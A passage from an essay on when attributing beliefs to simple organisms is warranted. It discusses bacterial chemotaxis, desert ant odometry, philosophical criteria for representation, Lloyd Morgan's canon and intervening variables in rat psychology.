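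The same group then asked why the cells get so little information. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that in shallow gradients the cells register about a hundredth of the information available, or less, because their own signalling is so noisy. Berg and Edward Purcell had argued in 1977 that bacteria sense about as well as physics permits, given that molecules reach the cell at random, and anyone who asked what a well-designed cell ought to believe might have guessed the same. The group could discover the shortfall only by measuring the noise in CheA, so here the intentional description depends on the mechanistic one.

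Two recent papers make the cell's poor sensing look less puzzling. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) uses simple models to show that running and tumbling can cancel much of the noise by symmetry and by averaging over time, even if the cell processes information badly. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) adds that cells may not need more information than they have, and that noisy run lengths may even help them disperse across patchy surroundings. Because this strategy works so well with almost no information, the cell's success is weak evidence that it has a belief about where the sugar is.

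It would also be hard to say what such a belief was about. Mattingly and colleagues used a chemical that resembles the amino acid aspartate but cannot feed the cells, and the cells swam towards it anyway. Their behaviour fits a false belief that there was food ahead just as well as a true belief that there was more of this chemical ahead.

Attributing belief to the bacterium is therefore useful only in the most technical sense, where the belief is a probability that helped to explain the shape of one curve. The short rule predicts what the cell does next just as well.

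### An ant on stilts

A foraging desert ant gets back to its nest by path integration, which means keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. It gets the direction from the pattern of light in the sky. A rule that used only the last ten seconds wouldn't get it home, because the nest is a hole in flat ground, often with no landmarks nearby, and the ant may have taken a very crooked route away from it.

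The simplest evidence comes from moving the ant. If an experimenter picks it up at the food and releases it somewhere else, it walks the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the food, then starts to search for the nest there. Its behaviour depends on where the nest would be if the ant had not been moved, and nothing at the release site indicates that location.

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, used this to find out how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a metal channel from the nest to a feeder, and caught them there. They lengthened the legs of some ants by gluing on pig bristles as stilts, shortened the legs of others by cutting them to stumps, and left the rest alone. They then gave each ant a piece of food, put it in a second channel parallel to the first, and recorded where the ant stopped walking steadily and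 began to pace back and forth in search of the nest.

| 25 ants in each group | Median search point, legs altered at the feeder | Median search point, altered legs both ways | Average stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal legs | 10.20 m | (not altered) | 13.0 mm |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m | 14.8 mm |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m | 8.6 mm |

The ants on stilts overshot and the ants on stumps fell short, as expected if an ant walks back about as many strides as it walked out. Wittlinger and colleagues tested the same ants again after they had walked from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs. Their strides were now the same length in both directions, and the errors had disappeared.

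The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. If we scale the normal distance by stride length, the ants on stumps should have searched at about 6.7 metres, close to where they did, but the ants on stilts should have searched at about 11.6 metres, and they searched at 15.3. Wittlinger and colleagues attributed the gap to walking speed, since faster ants take longer strides. Their corrected prediction of 14.25 metres assumes that ants on stilts walked at 0.48 metres a second, but the ants they timed averaged only 0.29. The experiment shows convincingly that strides matter, but not that they account for the whole error.

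The ants' speeds help to rule out the idea that they judge distance by time. Based on their average speeds, the normal ants walked for about 33 seconds before searching, the ants on stumps for about 41 and the ants on stilts for about 53. If they had been measuring time, these figures should have been similar. Earlier experiments showed that ants judge distance accurately while carrying loads, so they probably don't measure effort. They also do so in the dark and with the lower halves of their eyes covered, so they can't depend on watching the ground go by.

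Attributing to the ant on stilts a belief that the nest is farther on explains why it walks past the 10-metre point and searches where it does. But an observer who asked what the ant ought to believe after walking 10 metres would have predicted a search at 10 metres. To predict the false belief, she would need to know that the ant measures distance by its strides.

*The desert ant odometer* (2007), a follow-up study, reports that the ant's odometer accounts for stride length and walking speed as well as the number of steps. A total that adjusts for stride length is a measure of distance, and it goes wrong when a scientist changes the length of the ant's legs before the walk home.

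### How neurons can add up a journey

Recent work, mostly on bees and fruit flies, has begun to show how the central complex, a region in the middle of an insect's brain, might keep such a total. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes Thomas Stone and colleagues' model of the circuit in bees. One group of neurons tracks the insect's heading relative to the sky. Each responds most strongly to one of eight directions 45 degrees apart, and their combined activity forms a wave that peaks at the direction the insect is facing. Each neuron in a second group, called CPU4, adds up the insect's speed, weighted by how closely the heading matches that neuron's own direction.

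If the insect moves a distance d in direction φ, a neuron whose preferred direction is θ adds d × cos(φ − θ) to its total. Suppose the insect moves 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. The east neuron ends with 3, the north neuron with 4, and the north-east neuron with about 4.95. All eight values lie on a single wave whose height, 5, is the insect's distance from the nest in metres, and whose peak, 53 degrees north of east, is its direction from the nest. To get home, it must walk 5 metres in the opposite direction, along a line it has never travelled. This works for any route because the sum of two waves of the same frequency is another wave of that frequency. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, based on a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, suggests this as a reason why one population of the fly's neurons turns its activity into such waves.

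Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) extended the model in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*. With a few additions that they describe as hypothetical but neurally plausible, the same circuit can store the position of a feeder and guide the insect back to it or along shortcuts between feeders. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* describes the known circuitry as apparently complete for path integration, but notes that researchers still disagree about whether insects have anything like a map. No one has recorded the whole computation in a walking desert ant.

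If the model is roughly right, a stored pattern in the ant's brain represents where the nest is, even when the nest is out of sight. A description of the ant's neurons and what makes each one fire would not explain why following this pattern brings the ant home unless it also mentioned that the pattern matches the nest's direction and distance. The bacterium's methylation also represents something absent, since it reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. The difference between the two organisms is therefore less clear than it seemed, which is a problem for almost every proposed boundary.

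### Boundaries based on laws

Jerry Fodor wanted a theory on which people have mental representations and single-celled paramecia don't. His critics had complained that without a boundary, nothing would stop us from attributing content to paper clips. Silvers (1989) reports in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* that Fodor answered in 1986 by distinguishing nomic properties, which appear in laws of nature, as the intensity of light does, from properties that don't. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, because no law concerns crumpled shirts as such. On Fodor's view, paramecia respond selectively only to nomic properties, and a creature needs a representation to respond to something's being a crumpled shirt.

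The bacterium fits Fodor's view, because the rate at which a concentration changes is a nomic property, meaning one that figures in laws. The ant is a less clear case. Its senses respond to polarised light and the movement of its legs, which are nomic, but its behaviour is organised around its own nest, and there are no laws about being this ant's nest. We can say the ant responds to its nest only if we have already decided that its running total represents the nest. Otherwise, we can describe everything it does as a response to light and strides.

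The same goes for crumpled shirts, which a person recognises by their edges, folds and colours. If lawful properties like these can always explain the response, then responding to a nonnomic property can't show that representation is necessary. Silvers also thinks there are counterexamples to Fodor's arguments, and judges the arguments inconclusive.

José Luis Bermúdez also looks for a break in the laws, but between stimulus and behaviour. In *Thinking without Words* (2003) he argues that psychological explanation is called for only when no lawlike connection links what a creature senses to what it does. The bacterium seems not to meet this condition, because Mattingly and colleagues could use one simple equation to predict CheA's average response from the recent history of the signal. The ant seems to meet it, since two ants in the same place under the same sky will set off in different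 directions if they have come from different nests.

But if "what a creature senses" means only what it senses now, the bacterium meets Bermúdez's condition too. Of two cells in the same concentration, the one that has just come from a lower concentration will run and the other will tumble. If the phrase also covers what the creature sensed in the past, the ant fails along with the bacterium, because its strides and headings determine its total by a law. The condition distinguishes them only if we allow a few seconds of history and no more. Bermúdez could say instead that the ant's behaviour is more flexible, which is true, but then flexibility distinguishes them, and we need an account of it.

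### Constancy and learning

Tyler Burge holds that representation begins with perception, and that the mark of perception is constancy. This means a perceptual system must separate what belongs to the object from what belongs to the stimulation, as in the example of the grey cup. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he does not count a mere response to stimulation at the body's surface as representation.

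*E. coli* has something like a constancy. Above a certain concentration of attractant, its response depends on the proportional change, so a 10% rise has about the same effect whether there is a little attractant or a lot. If constancy meant only that a state stays the same while the stimulation varies, the bacterium would have it. Burge can exclude it by requiring an object at a distance, because *E. coli* registers the concentration at its own surface. That seems reasonable, and it shows that his boundary depends as much on the distance requirement as on constancy.

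The ant raises a different problem for Burge. Its running total isn't a perception of the nest or of anything else, and the ant still measures distance correctly in the dark. On Burge's view, whether the ant represents anything depends on whether its eyes have perceptual constancies, but the total is what sends it to a particular spot in the desert. Perceptual constancy may well be a good sign of perception but a poor test for states about places the animal isn't perceiving.

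In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that whether a state is a belief depends on how it came to control behaviour. He starts from states that indicate something, as a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor. Such a state becomes a belief when learning makes it cause a movement because of what it indicates. If natural selection produced the connection instead, what the state indicates explains why the species has that wiring, but not why the individual moves.

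This excludes the bacterium. Methylation changes within seconds, but it never changes CheA's function, and the connection from CheA to the motor comes from the genes. It also excludes the ant's journey home if the connection between the total and walking home is innate, as it seems to be. A remembered route to a feeder could count as a belief, because the ant learns it through experience and it leads back to that spot because food was there. In the extended model by Le Moël and colleagues, the two journeys use the same circuit and the same kind of state, so it would be odd if the ant had a belief about its food but none about its nest.

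Dretske could answer that the two states have different histories, and that he is explaining why they can cause movements at all. That difference is real, but it has little bearing on why an ant on stilts stops at 15 metres. The ant stops there because of what the total stands for and how the stilts made it wrong, however the total came to control the legs. Dretske's criterion is also generous, because a simple conditioned response can meet it. Experiments on rats directly address whether learning of the right kind shows that an animal has beliefs.

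### Many uses for one state

Kim Sterelny suggests looking at what a state does instead of where it came from. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) he distinguishes states that trigger one response from "decoupled" representations, which track some feature of the world without being tied to any one response. He takes beliefs to be decoupled. The previous section's thermostat came slightly closer to this, since one false reading made it both burn fuel and drain the pipes.

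The bacterium's state governs only how often it tumbles, unless changes inside the cell also count as responses, since CheA also drives CheB and therefore adaptation. The ant's total sets the direction of its walk and the place where it starts searching, and it also affects how the ant reacts to smells. Nests of *Cataglyphis fortis* give off carbon dioxide, which a returning ant can follow to the entrance. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden, 2026) reports that ants do not follow such a plume while their total indicates that they are far from home, which keeps them out of other colonies' nests. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes earlier findings that ants fight more readily when their total indicates that they are near home. Each of these effects makes sense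 if the ant takes itself to be at a certain distance from its nest. The attribution also predicts that a single error in the total should make an ant search in the wrong place, ignore the plume from its own nest and be too peaceful or too aggressive.

Spehr and colleagues also found a limit to this. An ant that fails to find its nest and begins to search builds up a new total, which also points towards the nest, but this total doesn't stop it from following a plume. If "the nest is over there" were a single belief, its effects should not depend on whether the ant got it by foraging or by searching. The difference may have good biological reasons, since a searching ant needs every clue it can get. Still, it looks more like several connections that natural selection added separately than like a belief the ant can use for any purpose.

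Sterelny's criterion handles the pair better than the others so far, but it gives a scale with no natural cutoff. The ant's state has at least four effects, and the bacterium's has one or two, depending on how we count. The criterion also doesn't exclude a state that sets off several unrelated reflexes, as a hormone can. To exclude such states, we would have to require that the responses all suit the same condition in the world, which is close to what success semantics requires of a belief.

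### Work for a representation to do

William Ramsey objects to calling something a representation merely because it responds reliably to something else. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) he asks what job a state does in a theory and whether that job involves representing. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, but it is only one step in a causal chain, and calling it a representation of the trigger explains nothing. He thinks many of the "detectors" in neuroscience are like the firing pin. For Ramsey, a state does count as a representation if the system uses it as a map or model, so that relations among its parts stand in for relations among things in the world.

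CheA looks like a firing pin, since sugar affects it and it affects CheY. One version of the single-molecule study, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, similarly warns that CheA's activity is "not necessarily the cell's representation" of past signals. The ant's total looks like a model, because adding waves in the brain corresponds to adding stretches of the journey. The ant gets home because this correspondence holds, so a description that left it out would not explain the ant's return.

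The bacterium and the ant clearly differ, but not as sharply as Ramsey needs. If Nakamura and Kobayashi are right, the bacterium's network is also a small model, in which receptor activity corresponds to a probability and methylation to a correction for expected changes of direction. Ramsey's demand doesn't rule this out in advance. Evidence that this part of the description explains very little of what the cell does counts against it, as does the mismatch between the fitted and measured constants. A better fit would strengthen the case for calling the network a model.

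Like Fodor's and Burge's proposals, Ramsey's demand concerns representation, not belief. A belief should also be able to serve different desires, as the woman's belief about the milk did. The ant's total has some of this independence, because it builds up during the whole outward journey but steers the ant only when it turns for home. The model by Le Moël and colleagues also compares the total with a stored feeder position to steer the insect towards food, so one total can serve a few different goals. Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues (2026), in *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories*, found that when ants recognise a familiar view, their memory of it does not move their legs directly but updates the direction in which they are trying to go. Several sources of information can therefore feed one goal direction.

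## Morgan's dog and the justification of the canon

Biologists now know a good deal about how an ant measures its journey. But in the 1890s nobody knew what happened in a dog's brain as it learned a trick, so people arguing about clever dogs had to compare one psychological explanation with another.

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan watched from the beginning as his fox terrier, Tony, learned to open an iron gate to get out into the road. The gate swung open under its own weight whenever something lifted the latch. Tony used to put his head between the railings and look out, first in one place and then in another, until one day he happened to do this under the latch and lifted it with the back of his head. He pulled his head back and went to look out somewhere else while the gate swung open. He needed ten or twelve of these accidents, over nearly three weeks, before he went straight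 to the latch every time.

A visitor who arrived in the fourth week would have seen Tony walk up to a gate, lift the latch and leave, and would probably have concluded that he understood latches. Many people reasoned this way. Arnet, who studies the history of science, notes that *Nature* published casual observations of animals every week. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) recounts that George Romanes, Morgan's friend and mentor, credited cats that opened latches with mechanical understanding.

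Morgan also tried to teach Tony to lift the latch with his muzzle, and failed. A dog that understood that the latch had to go up should have found this easy. But the failure is weaker evidence against insight than Tony's gradual learning through three weeks of accidents, because people also find it hard to change a habit, even when they know how the thing works. Only somebody who watched from the start could have seen that gradual learning. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, accordingly read Morgan's canon as part of an experimental programme that paid special attention to how behaviour develops.

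### The rule and its later qualification

Morgan stated the rule in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), writing that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". His scale runs from association and memory up to the perception of relations, conceptual thought and reasoning. Morgan used "intelligence" to mean learning from experience, so by his standards Tony was intelligent but did not reason.

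In 1903 Morgan wrote of "processes" instead of "faculties" and added a qualification, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes in full. The canon "by no means excludes" a higher interpretation "if we already have independent evidence" that the animal has the higher processes. He had already implied this qualification in his reply to readers who thought the rule ungenerous to animals. They asked why we shouldn't explain a dog's kindness by a noble motive, as we readily do a neighbour's. Morgan answered that we know on other grounds that our neighbours have both higher and lower motives, but we don't yet know this about dogs.

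Morgan also expected the objection that reason is often the simpler explanation of a clever act. He agreed that it may seem simpler, but "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". An earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than a stream wearing away the rock over ages. So it is odd that the canon became famous as a rule in favour of simple explanations. Thomas lists writers who read it that way from 1899 onwards and largely blames a history of psychology by E. G. Boring, first published in 1929, which linked the canon to Ockham's razor.

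Others remember the canon as a ban on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to animals. The *Encyclopedia of Animal Cognition and Behavior* (2019) ranks this as the second most common misrepresentation of the canon. Morgan's own method did not exclude human traits, because he thought that psychologists must first learn the laws of mind from their own experience and then interpret animals' conduct in light of that experience.

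### What carries over to the indispensability test

Both explanations of Tony are psychological. Even on the lower one, he sees the railings, wants to be in the road and connects looking out at a certain spot with getting there. Morgan was choosing between two accounts of the dog's mind, whereas the indispensability test compares an account of a mind with an account of a mechanism. Tony may therefore have beliefs without understanding latches, if "he thinks he can get out by putting his head there" predicts or unifies his behaviour better than a description of his nerves would.

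Some of Morgan's rule carries over to this test. Both require us to state a rival explanation before crediting an animal with anything, and both reject the richer explanation in a tie. Morgan's 1903 qualification also carries over. We don't need a belief to explain why a woman blinks at a puff of air, but that doesn't show she has no beliefs, so the test has to consider everything a system does.

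If accident and practice produced Tony's trick, then insight didn't, so evidence for the lower explanation is evidence against the higher one. A belief and a pattern of nerve activity need not compete in this way because, as Souza Filho argued against Burge, the belief may consist in the nerve activity.

The two rules also treat unification differently. If Tony had opened latches, lifted lids and slid bolts, each at first sight, one could still invent a separate lucky accident in his past to explain each trick. Morgan's wording seems to favour these accidents as long as they could explain the behaviour. Under the indispensability test, we choose the better explanation, and here one belief about how fastenings work would cover all the cases.

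In the early twentieth century, many psychologists came to use the canon against mental explanation in general. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, calls this version the Prohibitive Canon and quotes a 1943 textbook that attributes it to Morgan. According to the textbook, an experimenter should appeal to the situation, the behaviour and the bodily machinery, but never to a mind. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, argues that people have misunderstood the rule and extended it to cases it does not fit. The prohibitive version is closer than Morgan's own to the indispensability test, because it compares mental explanations with mechanistic ones, but it always rejects the mental ones. Fitzpatrick objects that it assumes only humans have mental states, when that is a question for research. He thinks psychologists may posit memories to explain behaviour, just as physicists posit particles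 they cannot see to explain what they can see.

In *Morgan's Quaker Gun and the Species of Belief*, Curry reads Morgan's canon as being as harmless as a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon. On this reading, Morgan asked only that researchers consider the other fair interpretations before accepting the first one that comes to mind. Curry also distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other and to animals in everyday life from the states inside the head that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. A neighbour who says that Tony thinks he can get out by the latch is attributing an everyday belief, and a discovery about Tony's brain might not contradict her. Of the three readings of the indispensability test, the pragmatic and constitutive readings suit everyday beliefs, while the evidential reading makes most sense if there is some inner state for the evidence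 to reveal.

### Morgan's argument from evolution

Morgan defended his canon by appeal to natural selection. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two assumptions behind his defence. These are the first two steps below, and the remaining steps show one way to get from them to the canon.

1. Any organism that has a higher mental faculty also has the lower one.
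2. A new mental faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage.
3. If the lower faculty is enough to produce an action, the higher faculty provides no new advantage as far as that action is concerned.
4. So the action gives us no reason to think that the higher faculty evolved, and we should explain it by the lower one.

Most philosophers have thought Morgan's argument fatally flawed, including the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober in 1998. He objected, roughly, that natural selection may or may not have given dogs the power to reason. That is a good reason not to assume that dogs are like us, but it isn't a reason to conclude that they lack reason. We should suspend judgement, and Morgan's canon seems to require more than that.

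The two assumptions give Morgan an answer. On the first, both sides agree that Tony can learn by trial and error, so they disagree only about whether he can also reason. On the second, if dogs can reason, that ability must have brought some benefit. If nothing dogs do requires reason, it is hard to see what the benefit was. In the 2025 paper, Sober and Hayley Clatterbuck therefore reject the usual verdict, though they say their main aim is to place the argument within Morgan's larger framework, not to defend it or the canon.

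The third step of the argument also needs care, because it holds only if the lower faculty does the job as quickly and reliably as the higher one would. Reason would have helped Tony, since a dog that understood latches would have got out on the first afternoon instead of after nearly three weeks. Where the lower faculty does worse, we can look for the difference in the animal's behavior, as Morgan did.

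The second assumption is also doubtful, because some traits arise as by-products of others. Even if it is true, an ability that evolved for one purpose can be used for another. If dogs had evolved the ability to reason because it helped them hunt, Tony might have used it on the gate, even though trial and error would have been enough. Morgan's qualification about independent evidence allows for this, but it also means that applying the argument to one action at a time can't settle much.

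The argument doesn't support the indispensability test either. Morgan understood reason as an addition to a mind that could exist without it, so it makes sense to ask what the addition was for. But if having a belief consists in the mechanism being arranged a certain way, the belief is not an addition to the mechanism, and natural selection could have favoured the arrangement because it gave the animal that belief.

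### Nine meanings of "simpler"

Despite Morgan's remark about simplicity, parsimony has remained the usual justification for the canon. But it is difficult to say what makes one explanation of an animal's behavior simpler than another. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (Voudouris, 2026) collects nine definitions of simplicity from the literature. The last column of the table applies each of them to Tony.

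| Kind of simplicity | The simpler hypothesis appeals to processes that... | Simpler account of Tony |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | are most like those behind human behaviour | insight |
| Ubiquity | are more common among animals | trial and error |
| Recency | evolved longer ago | trial and error |
| Biological process | use less energy | probably trial and error |
| Computational | are more efficient to compute | probably trial and error |
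| Cladistic | an ancestral species already had | trial and error |
| Ontological | have fewer distinct sub-processes | trial and error |
| Representational | involve simpler mental representations | trial and error |
| Minimal experience | need less learning to produce the behaviour | insight |

Trial and error is the simpler explanation in most of the rows, but counting definitions doesn't justify preferring it. The first row uses the kind of simplicity that Morgan rejected. The last is a serious rival, because insight would need one look at the latch, while trial and error needed ten or twelve accidents. Usually nobody has seen the animal's past, so an associative explanation has to assume that the necessary experiences took place. Morgan had watched Tony's experiences, so he didn't have to assume them.

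Voudouris uses a recent dispute about puffins to show how the definitions conflict. In 2020, Fayet, Hansen and Biro reported two birds that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, one in Wales and another in Iceland four years later, which they recorded. They concluded that puffins use tools. A critic, Farrar, thought it more likely that the birds were playing with the sticks and scratched themselves by accident. Birds often scratch themselves with their beaks, waterbirds such as herons play with objects, and few animals use tools, so ubiquity favours Farrar's explanation. Others replied that puffins build nests, which demands fine control and a sense of what different materials are good for. If so, tool use needs nothing that puffins don't already have, and by that measure it is at least as simple an explanation as Farrar's.

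Fitzpatrick reports an argument by Sober about related species that sharpens the conflict, along with a similar one by the primatologist Frans de Waal. Suppose that people and chimpanzees behave alike in some respect, and that people do so by reasoning. If a common ancestor already reasoned, one evolutionary change accounts for both species. If chimpanzees use some other mechanism, evolution had to produce two mechanisms, one in each line. If we prefer the explanation that requires fewer changes, we should choose the higher one for the chimpanzee, even though the canon recommends the lower.

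This argument depends on the chimpanzee's mechanism being new. If the mechanism is associative learning, which nearly all vertebrates have, then only the human line had to change. Both hypotheses then require one change, so the count no longer favours reasoning. A defender of the higher explanation could still ask why monkeys, which also learn by association, don't behave the same way. Sober's argument gives little support to the claim that Tony reasoned, since dogs are only distant relatives of ours and the same argument would have to cover the many mammals in between.

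Even the definitions that look most like facts about evolution have problems. According to the philosopher Irina Meketa, whom Voudouris cites, the claim that simple conditioning is widespread depends partly on researchers having preferred conditioning as an explanation whenever it was sufficient. If so, the claim can't be used to justify that preference. "Simpler" also has a statistical meaning, under which a model with fewer adjustable parameters is simpler. This meaning matters in the dispute over what chimpanzees know about each other.

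Voudouris proposes using simplicity to come up with hypotheses but no longer to choose between them. Looking for a simpler explanation of the puffins' behaviour led people to consider play, nest-building and courtship displays, all of which were worth checking. The search is useful whether or not simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

### Following the evidence instead

Fitzpatrick wants to drop the canon altogether, and he argues for this by distinguishing versions of it that people often confuse. Besides the prohibitive version, the Conservative Canon requires researchers to conclude that the lower process is at work whenever the evidence is inconclusive. The Restraining Canon requires only that they exclude the lower explanation before accepting the higher one. The Cautionary Canon is just a reminder of past mistakes such as Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic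 but was responding to his questioners' small movements.

Fitzpatrick mainly criticizes the conservative version. People usually defend the canon on the grounds that we are too quick to find human abilities in animals. But that doesn't justify accepting a lower explanation without evidence, and denying an ability that an animal has is also an error. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks we should for now refuse to attribute to animals any thoughts about their own thoughts, because simpler processes could explain the experiments. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism", because it seems to treat a lower explanation as established once someone has thought of it.

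Carruthers and the psychologist Sara Shettleworth defend the canon better, arguing that lower processes are more common in nature and therefore more probable before we look at any particular experiment. Fitzpatrick agrees that background knowledge can count. Thinking about one's own thoughts is probably too demanding for a fruit fly. But he doubts that we know enough to say this about animals in general, and cites work by Randy Gallistel, who argues that the traditional models of association can't even explain the standard conditioning experiments. Where the defence works, it relies on what we know about the species, so the canon itself adds nothing.

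In place of the canon, Fitzpatrick recommends Evidentialism, under which we accept an explanation, higher or lower, only as far as the evidence supports it over its rivals. Tony's case shows that this changes little in practice. Insight predicts sudden success, but Tony succeeded gradually, as trial and error predicts, so Morgan could have reached his conclusion without the canon. The visitor in the fourth week had no evidence either way and should have suspended judgement.

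The indispensability test has the same ambiguity that Fitzpatrick finds in the canon. Attributing a belief only where doing so explains more could mean that in other cases we should withhold the attribution, or that we should deny that the system has the belief. The evidential reading supports only withholding, since a tie between two explanations is not evidence that either is false. The constitutive reading supports denial, because on that reading a system that fails the test does not meet a requirement for having beliefs.

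### Association and cognition

When researchers apply the canon today, the lower explanation is usually associative, meaning that the animal has formed links between stimuli, responses and outcomes through repeated pairing, as Tony came to link one spot at the railings with getting out. A cognitive explanation is that the animal has states that represent how things are and uses them in processes such as planning or reasoning. Experimenters who claim to have found cognition in an animal routinely include controls to rule out the associative explanation.

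It is hard to say exactly what this distinction separates. Tony's link might be a bare connection between seeing the spot and pushing his head there, or it might connect the spot with the thought of being in the road, in which case it looks a lot like a belief. An explanation can therefore be associative and still attribute beliefs. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, thinks there aren't two basic kinds of process. Researchers often come up with hypotheses by analogy, some with human psychology and others with the theory of associative learning. The two labels reflect these starting points, and make a complicated set of related hypotheses look like two distinct groups.

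In *Simple minds* (2012), Heyes defends associative explanation but gives up the canon as its justification. She uses research on cooperation in chimpanzees to describe two opposite mistakes. "Association-blindness" is the failure to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour, even though it occurs in a wide range of animals and strongly shapes complex human behaviour. "Simple-mindedness" is the assumption that an associative explanation is better than a cognitive one whenever both are available. Heyes rejects this assumption, arguing that Morgan's justification of the canon and the later ones fail. She recommends that researchers spell out both hypotheses in enough detail to test them against each other.

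Her remark about people raises a problem with the standard we hold animals to. Cameron Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's canon, meet Hume's dictum*, argues that researchers often compare animals with an exaggerated picture of human thought, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". Most people who open a garden gate couldn't explain how its latch works. Somebody showed them how to open it, or they fiddled with it until it opened, and now they do it without thinking. If a dog has to grasp the principle of the lever to count as understanding the latch, many people who use the gate don't understand it either.

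Even if Tony understood nothing, Buckner's charge shows that the higher and lower explanations may be closer than they look, because the human behavior that defines the higher one often involves much of what the lower one describes. The same applies to belief. A woman who goes to the fridge every morning may be acting largely from habit, so she will sometimes fail the indispensability test if it requires that no habit could produce the same walk.

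### What researchers say about the canon

Farrar and colleagues (2021) surveyed 210 researchers for *The hidden side of animal cognition research*. Over 70% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that Morgan's canon is important for interpreting experiments on animal cognition. Many of those who added comments recognised that the canon has several interpretations and warned against applying it blindly. Those who defended it mostly defended a related principle, such as parsimony or evolutionary relatedness. So the researchers who agreed probably did not all have the same rule in mind.

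*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, 2025) later surveyed practitioners on what they take the canon and the distinction to mean. Halina, a co-author, describes it in *Morgan's Canon* (2026) as a qualitative study of more than 200 comparative psychologists, and cites it for the point that most people now read the canon as a rule of parsimony. The survey also found that scientists do not seem to see the canon as drawing a line between association and cognition, although published discussions often use it that way. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it less dogmatically than they used to.

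Both surveys record what researchers say, which may differ from what they do. Fitzpatrick thinks many who state the conservative version of the canon follow the restraining version in practice.

Voudouris, Cheke and Halina report in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* that 75 of 319 participants (about 24%) used computational models in their research, according to an earlier manuscript of the later survey. They expect this share to grow, and they note that people tend to regard a hypothesis as simpler merely because it is stated mathematically. Still, a model makes definite predictions, which a phrase such as "mere association" does not. Without a model, a critic can explain almost any trick by supposing that the animal had the right experiences, and it is hard to say what behaviour would prove the critic wrong.

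## The rat and belief as an intervening variable

Psychologists control nearly everything that happens to a laboratory rat, so they know much more about its past than Morgan's visitor knew about Tony's. They can change one cause of its behaviour at a time and ask whether it helps to posit a state between the causes and the behaviour. Belief would be such a state, but thirst is a simpler example.

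In 1959 the American psychologist Neal Miller used thirst to explain why it makes sense to posit an unobservable state. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or gets an injection of salt solution. A thirsty rat drinks more, presses a lever faster to get water, and keeps drinking even when the water is bitter with quinine. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine links. If all the causes act through thirst, six links are enough, with three leading into thirst and three leading out.

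With n causes and m effects, there are n × m direct links but only n + m links through a single variable. The variable therefore saves this many links:

nm − (n + m) = (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1

With ten causes and ten effects, an intervening variable saves 80 links out of 100. With two causes and three effects, it saves one. With two of each it saves nothing, and with only one cause or only one effect it adds a link. This quantifies Bennett's complaint about the animal that waves its tentacles at one chemical, since putting a belief between one stimulus and one movement takes two links instead of one. For similar reasons, Bennett argues that we can't interpret a single episode of behaviour and have to look at how an animal responds to whole classes of sensory input.

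A small number of links is only a modest reason to believe in thirst. A better reason is that thirst rules out many possible results. Suppose rats drink the same amount after twelve hours without water as after eating a certain amount of dry food. If both treatments act only through thirst, they must also make rats press the lever equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. If they didn't, a single variable would not be enough to explain the results. Nine separate links could have any strengths, so they predict none of this.

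### A summary or a hidden state

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noted that psychologists used the term "intervening variable" for two different things. They proposed keeping it for a quantity that only summarises observed relations, as electrical resistance summarises how much current a given voltage produces. Such a summary is correct as long as the relations hold. They called a posited entity or process, such as an electron, a hypothetical construct. A claim about a hypothetical construct has "surplus meaning", so it can be false even if all the observations fit it. For example, the theory that a gas consists of tiny moving particles implies that its pressure times its volume is constant at a given temperature, but that constancy doesn't imply that the particles exist.

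A summary can easily turn into a construct without anyone noticing. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is libido, which psychoanalysts may introduce as a name for a set of sexual needs and then use to explain symptoms by saying that it flows or gets dammed up, though nothing in the nervous system seems to behave like a fluid in pipes. MacCorquodale and Meehl also looked at an equation by the psychologist Clark Hull, in which an animal's "habit strength" depends on four things an experimenter can measure, such as the number of rewards and the delay before them. They counted 15 equivalent ways to group those four into intervening variables, and the choice among them is only a matter of convenience.

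If thirst is a summary of what the experimenter has done to the rats, then rats treated identically are equally thirsty. If it is a hidden state, some may be thirstier than others, which she can test. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains that data on one stimulus and one response can't show whether there is a state between them, but data on two responses may. Among rats that have all gone twelve hours without water, the ones that drink most should also press fastest if both responses depend on how thirsty each rat is. If deprivation affects drinking and pressing by separate routes, there should be no such pattern. The pattern would be evidence for some shared state, though that state might be general vigour instead of thirst.

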